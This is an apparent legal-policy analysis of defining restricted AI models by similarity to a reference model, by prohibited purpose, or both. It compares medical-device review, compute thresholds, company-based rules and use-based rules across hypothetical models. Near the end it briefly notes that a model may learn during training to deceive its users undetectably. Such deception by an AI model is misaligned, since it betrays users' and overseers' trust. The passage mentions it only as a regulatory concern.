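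The wording of a law determines whether it covers F. A ban on possessing models "made or adapted" for the forbidden use might not cover a seller who passes on R's weights with a manual. It would be more likely to cover one who runs R as an online service with special instructions, because that seller made the service. A ban on *supplying* a model for the forbidden use covers both sellers. Under the European definition of intended purpose, F's advertising and instructions are evidence of what its provider intends. An authority could therefore order the seller to withdraw F while R's developer continued to sell the same weights to everyone else.

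## Combining similarity and purpose in one definition

Most courts read the Analogue Act as requiring both a similar structure and an actual, claimed or intended effect. An AI law could likewise require both similarity to a covered model and a prohibited purpose, or it could treat either as sufficient.

### What lawmakers and researchers have proposed

A limited search in October 2026 found no bill, draft treaty or paper that defines restricted AI models by both similarity and purpose. This is weak evidence that none exists. State lawmakers alone introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

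The performance clause that California's legislature removed from SB 1047 is the closest American text on similarity, but it had no purpose test. The closest treaty text on purpose is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Under Article II of the draft treaty, countries would assume that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption depends on the amount of compute, not on a comparison with another model.

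Other draft treaties also rely on compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement presents these thresholds as a way to formalise a ban on developing technologies that may lead to superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium above a set amount of compute.

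### Two illustrative definitions

The following definitions are illustrations, not quotations from any proposal. Both use the same two conditions:

- (a) the model scores no more than 5 percentage points below a named reference model on a published set of general tests;
- (b) someone has made, adapted or supplied the model for a use that the statute prohibits.

A model is restricted under the *joint definition* if it meets both (a) and (b), and under the *either-or definition* if it meets at least one of them. Condition (a) has no upper limit, so a model that outperforms the reference model also meets it.

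The table applies both definitions to the six hypothetical models, with R as the reference model. It assumes that the forbidden use in F's advertising is on the statute's list.

| Model | Meets (a), similarity? | Meets (b), purpose? | Joint definition | Either-or definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: compressed copy of R | Yes, unless compression costs more than 5 points | No evidence | Not restricted | Restricted |
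| B: R fine-tuned on virology papers | Probably | Not shown by the papers alone | Restricted only with more evidence of purpose | Probably restricted |
| C: independent, far weaker | No | No evidence | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| D: distilled from R | Yes | No evidence | Not restricted | Restricted |
| E: independent rival | Yes, if the tests confirm that it matches R | No evidence | Not restricted | Restricted |
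| F: R sold for a forbidden use | Yes | Yes | Restricted | Restricted |

The joint definition clearly restricts only F. It exempts A, even though A is a copy of R and can do nearly everything R can. A legislature that adopted it would still need a separate rule for copies.

D meets condition (a) because it scored within 5 points of R in the earlier test on shared questions. The fact that it learned from R does not count toward this condition. If condition (a) required matching weights instead, neither D nor E would meet it. If it required descent from R through weights or outputs, D would meet it but E would not.

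E's developer copied nothing and had no forbidden purpose, but the either-or definition still restricts E. That makes sense if the law is meant to control what models can do, since a dangerous ability is just as dangerous when developed independently. But general test scores don't show whether E has that ability. The definition would also cover more ordinary models every year, because matching R keeps getting cheaper. The joint definition avoids this, but it would leave E unrestricted even if E could do everything harmful that R can.

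Condition (b) makes no difference to the either-or results in the table, because the only model that clearly meets it, F, also meets (a). It would matter if C's maker adapted C for a forbidden use. C might be useless for that purpose, or it might be excellent at one harmful task despite its poor general scores. The either-or definition would restrict C in both cases, and the joint definition would restrict it in neither. An examiner would have to test C on the harmful task to tell the two cases apart.

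The choice between "and" and "or" also affects error rates. Suppose that errors on the two conditions are independent, and that each condition wrongly appears to be met for 5% of harmless models. The joint definition then wrongly restricts 0.05², or 0.25%, of harmless models, while the either-or definition restricts 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If investigators can prove each condition for 80% of the models that meet both, the joint definition restricts 0.8², or 64%, of those models, and the either-or definition restricts 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

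The joint definition is therefore better suited to a criminal ban, where a wrongful conviction does serious harm. The either-or definition could be tolerable for a light duty, such as notifying a regulator or allowing it to run tests.

### Choices the drafters would have to make

Developers shouldn't choose the reference model, R, for their own products, because they would pick one that their model does not resemble. An agency could choose R from a registry such as the one *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes. Under this proposal, developers would register frontier models before public deployment, report their architecture, training compute and test results, and review the entries twice a year. Related models could be grouped into families. The paper recommends against including licensing requirements in the registry, so a restriction would need a separate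 law. The agency would also need lasting access to R, since it could not compare new models with R if R's developer withdrew it.

A definition based on similarity to a named model should also include the government's reason for naming that model. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary, describes export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found the order so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Londoño objects that nobody knew what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Without that information, a rival company could not tell which similarities to those models mattered.

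The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is inconclusive. When R and D answered *different* sets of 500 questions, the interval for D's score relative to R's ran from −6.1 to +2.1 points. If the government must prove that D is no more than 5 points worse than R, D stays unrestricted, because it could be 6.1 points worse. If D's maker must instead prove that D is more than 5 points worse, D is restricted, because it could be 2.1 points better.

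The treaty's presumption about aims would shift the burden of proving purpose to the developer. An American criminal law could not simply copy this presumption, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume the intent that the prosecution has to prove. A civil licensing law would have more freedom to make the applicant prove its purpose.

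Drafters also have to decide what a developer must know to be liable. If an AI law required actual knowledge of similarity, much as *McFadden* requires knowledge in analogue cases, E's developer could avoid liability by never comparing E with R. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that rules triggered by dangerous properties give developers an incentive not to investigate or disclose those properties. Requiring developers to run specified tests would remove much of this incentive, and the law could protect developers that ran the tests honestly from punishment if the results were wrong.

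A developer also needs to know whether it can get a binding ruling before it spends money on training. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty would require countries to report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international agency in advance, and to include the training code and a compute estimate. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run would be approved, but the agency could extend its review any number of times, subject to appeal. A separate division would answer researchers' questions about which research the treaty restricts.

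A ruling issued before training could cover only the training plan, but it could guarantee that the model would be unrestricted if its final scores stayed below a set level. The ruling would have to bind the government. According to Londoño, Anthropic claimed to have worked with officials to test its model and received assurances that it was safe, but the government imposed export controls anyway.

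Research exemptions matter most for the purpose condition. A laboratory that fine-tunes R to help with a forbidden task has still adapted R for that task, even if it only wants to find out how dangerous R could become. The Convention on Cybercrime protects authorised testing for this reason. The proposed treaty would let two-thirds of its executive council approve exemptions for work such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

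Researchers could also lose access to models that are similar to R by design. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to publish small "analog models" for outside safety research. Each would have 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters, use the same training data and a similar architecture, and be distilled from the original. If R has a trillion parameters, its analog would have 5 to 50 billion. The analog would probably score too low to meet condition (a), but a rule based on descent could restrict it unless the law included an exemption.

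### The medical device rule

American law already combines purpose and technological similarity for medical devices. Section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to many moderate-risk devices. A manufacturer must notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a new one and show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device that is already legally on the market, called the *predicate*. The comparison works as follows:

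1. The manufacturer chooses a predicate.
2. The FDA compares the intended uses. If they differ, the new device is not equivalent.
3. The FDA compares technological characteristics, such as design, materials and energy source. If they are the same, the device is equivalent.
4. If they differ, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and that the differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

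Like the joint definition, the rule uses "and", but here similarity benefits the manufacturer. A new device that is not equivalent goes by default into the class with the strictest review, though the manufacturer can ask for a lower classification. The FDA can therefore leave the burden of proof with the manufacturer, which has the technical data and cannot lawfully sell the device until the agency clears it. An AI law that restricted models because they were similar would instead give developers an incentive to show that their models were different, and the government would have to find the evidence of similarity itself.

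Under the 510(k) process, manufacturers also get a decision before they sell a device, which the Analogue Act does not provide. But clearance is evidence of safety only if the predicate is safe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court observed that the process focuses on equivalence rather than safety. Manufacturers can also use a cleared device as the next predicate, so small differences can accumulate over a chain of comparisons.

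The intended-use step would do little to distinguish general-purpose models from one another. The FDA judges a device's intended use mainly from its proposed labelling, which can be quite specific for a catheter or a hearing aid. If R and E are both labelled as general assistants, they have the same intended use, and so does almost every other chatbot. The result would then depend almost entirely on the comparison of technology.

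An Illinois General Assembly bill uses a simpler version of this idea, with no purpose condition. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a transparency report. Neither requirement applies if the developer does not reasonably foresee that the model will differ materially, in capabilities or critical risks, from one it has already evaluated in a similar way. The developer makes this comparison itself, without an agency decision like the FDA's.

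Londoño considers the FDA's process deeply flawed and a poor model for AI. He still thinks it has advantages over the way the White House handled Anthropic's models, because the FDA has to make technical decisions about specific risks, under rules set by Congress.

### Legal risks in the United States

The first risk is a lack of fair notice. If an AI statute said only "substantially similar", a court could face the problem in *Forbes*, where experts disagreed on both the answer and the method. Condition (a) specifies a margin and published tests, but it is more precise only if the law also fixes the testing conditions. GPT-6 Astra's score, for example, varied widely with the harness. Even a precise score would not give notice before training, when the developer can only predict it. A duty to test before release would therefore be easier to defend than punishment for training a model that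 turned out to be similar.

Another risk is that an agency may lack the power to fill in the details. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency without clear authority to define a term has to persuade the courts that its reading is right. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with the term "small electric motor", which the Energy Department interpreted in 2010 to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. A court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's reading in 2011, but a similar reading would be easier to challenge today.

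"Similar or greater performance" would invite the same dispute. If Congress enacted SB 1047's performance clause without authorising an agency to set the qualifying amount of compute each year, a developer could challenge every new figure the agency set. Even express authority to update compute thresholds might not let the agency switch to another measure. Congress could avoid these disputes by authorising an agency to name reference models, choose the tests and set the margin.

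But a very broad authorisation could raise two further objections. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle". The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down laws only twice, both in 1935, and it kept this lenient test in 2025. The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. A statute that directed an agency to restrict models "similar to dangerous ones" would be more exposed to both objections than one that listed the dangerous abilities.

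Agencies are also slow. Notice and public comment on a federal rule can take several months to several years, and White House review can add months more. By the time an agency finished its rule on R, developers might have moved on to stronger models. State legislatures are not bound by these federal doctrines, but they can be equally reluctant to delegate. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Instead, a state department would make annual recommendations to the legislature.

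Free speech is a less settled issue. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to develop models but not the weights. Engineers write and discuss algorithms as text, whereas weights are machine instructions that people cannot read. Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein*, a dispute over export licences for an encryption program, in which the courts treated the program's source code as speech. However, *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and critics could argue that a language model's function cannot be separated from its expression.

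If Mark and Scher are right, the choice of similarity test affects the constitutional risk, because a ban on releasing weights that match R's would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing research about R's architecture. They describe secrecy orders for research as classic prior restraints, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to treat approval rules for model releases more leniently, as administrative prior restraints. Such rules still need safeguards, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and access to a court. The treaty's unlimited extensions would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

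The purpose condition uses speech, in the form of F's advertising and instructions, as evidence of what the seller supplies F for. This should be lawful if the advertised use is illegal. In Hoffman Estates, the Supreme Court held that a village could regulate or ban commercial speech that proposed an illegal transaction.

### Plain thresholds and lists of features

A low enough compute threshold can cover D and E without comparing either to R. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Applied to new training, these limits would prohibit the training of C, D and E, as well as B's fine-tuning, which used 40 times the limit for further training. The limits would miss A and F because their makers did little or no training.

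Officials could enforce these limits sooner than a similarity test. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological obstacle to defining compute thresholds, but think that defining capability thresholds still needs significant effort.

But such a threshold also covers models that pose little danger. C is far weaker than R, but its training exceeded the treaty's limit tenfold. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24, so new training on the scale of either model would be illegal. They accept this because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a threshold that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Because models trained at the threshold will become more capable as algorithms improve, they also propose restricting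 research on algorithms.

A law can also combine a compute threshold with capability tests. In comments on California's draft AI policy report, the Institute for Law and AI calls capability evaluations a particularly promising complement to compute thresholds. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill had a similar structure. According to the text quoted by the blogger Zvi in *RTFB*, the bill's lowest tier was for systems with no capabilities likely to pose major security risks, and the bill initially placed a system there if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP.

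A class definition would list technical features, such as training methods, data types or architectures. A developer could check its plans against the list before training, as a chemist can check a planned compound against the definition of the fentanyl class. But no such list predicts which models can cause a particular harm.

The treaty does use a list for *research*. The restricted subjects include improvements to frontier training methods, training spread across many locations, and work on kinds of AI other than machine learning. The treaty's annotations show how such categories become outdated, using the example of AlphaGo, a leading AI system in 2016 that does not fit neatly into the modern division between pre-training, post-training and running a finished model. The treaty would therefore let officials revise the list, which gives up some of the certainty that makes a list attractive.

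### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They argue that companies at the frontier change much more slowly than models do, and that legislators can track spending more easily than technical properties.

They support this with the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, rather than making it much larger, as many people had expected. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A performance comparison might have covered it, but they doubt that anyone can yet specify which dangerous properties to compare or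 how to measure them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument also weighs against using drug law as a model. Nothing a manufacturer does after shipping a drug can normally make it riskier, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one product at a time. But a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring, security and staff vetting.

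Some dangers arise only when models are combined. For example, a developer might have a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks knowledge about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Together, they could create a serious risk that neither poses alone. A test that compared each model separately with R could miss this risk, but a regulator supervising the whole company might notice it.

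Ball and Ramakrishnan raise another problem for tests of descent. Suppose a covered model discovers a new architecture, and its developer uses that architecture to train a second model with too little compute to be covered. It is unclear whether the second model should count as descending from the first, or whether the answer should change if people did much of the work. They claim only that a law based on models has to answer many such questions precisely, not that the questions are unanswerable.

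Those who favour regulating models can reply that published weights are like a shipped drug, because the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw them. A company rule also misses cheap models. D cost about $20 million in compute and E about $50 million, so their makers would be far below the $1 billion threshold unless they spent heavily on other research. Ball and Ramakrishnan chose a high threshold to spare small companies and concentrate the government's limited expertise on the largest developers. Their approach works best while only those developers can build the most dangerous systems, which distillation and falling training costs make less certain.

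Recent laws combine the two approaches. While amending SB 53, California's legislature excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with a federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same revenue threshold. According to Roll Call, developers above that threshold would have to publish frameworks that address whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

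### Regulating uses

The remaining alternative is to punish harmful uses rather than restrict models. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants Congress to override state laws on how developers design and train AI models. States would still enforce general laws, such as consumer protection statutes, and federal agencies would act against demonstrated harms. A court could then punish a fraud without deciding whether the model used was similar to another model or what its developer had designed it for. Good performance alone would not subject the developers of D and E to restrictions.

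Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that many harmful uses are already illegal, but they doubt that new laws on AI uses would be less burdensome than laws on models. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs and services. Read literally, the bill might have required both documents from a business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement.

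They also point out that some risks arise before anyone uses a model, including during training. Users usually cannot tell whether a model has learned to deceive them.

Laws that forbid certain uses work well against F, whose seller openly promotes one of those uses. They do much less about E if it can help someone make a biological weapon but nobody has yet tried. The main reason to restrict some models before anyone misuses them is that a court can't undo an epidemic the way it can order a fraudster to repay victims.
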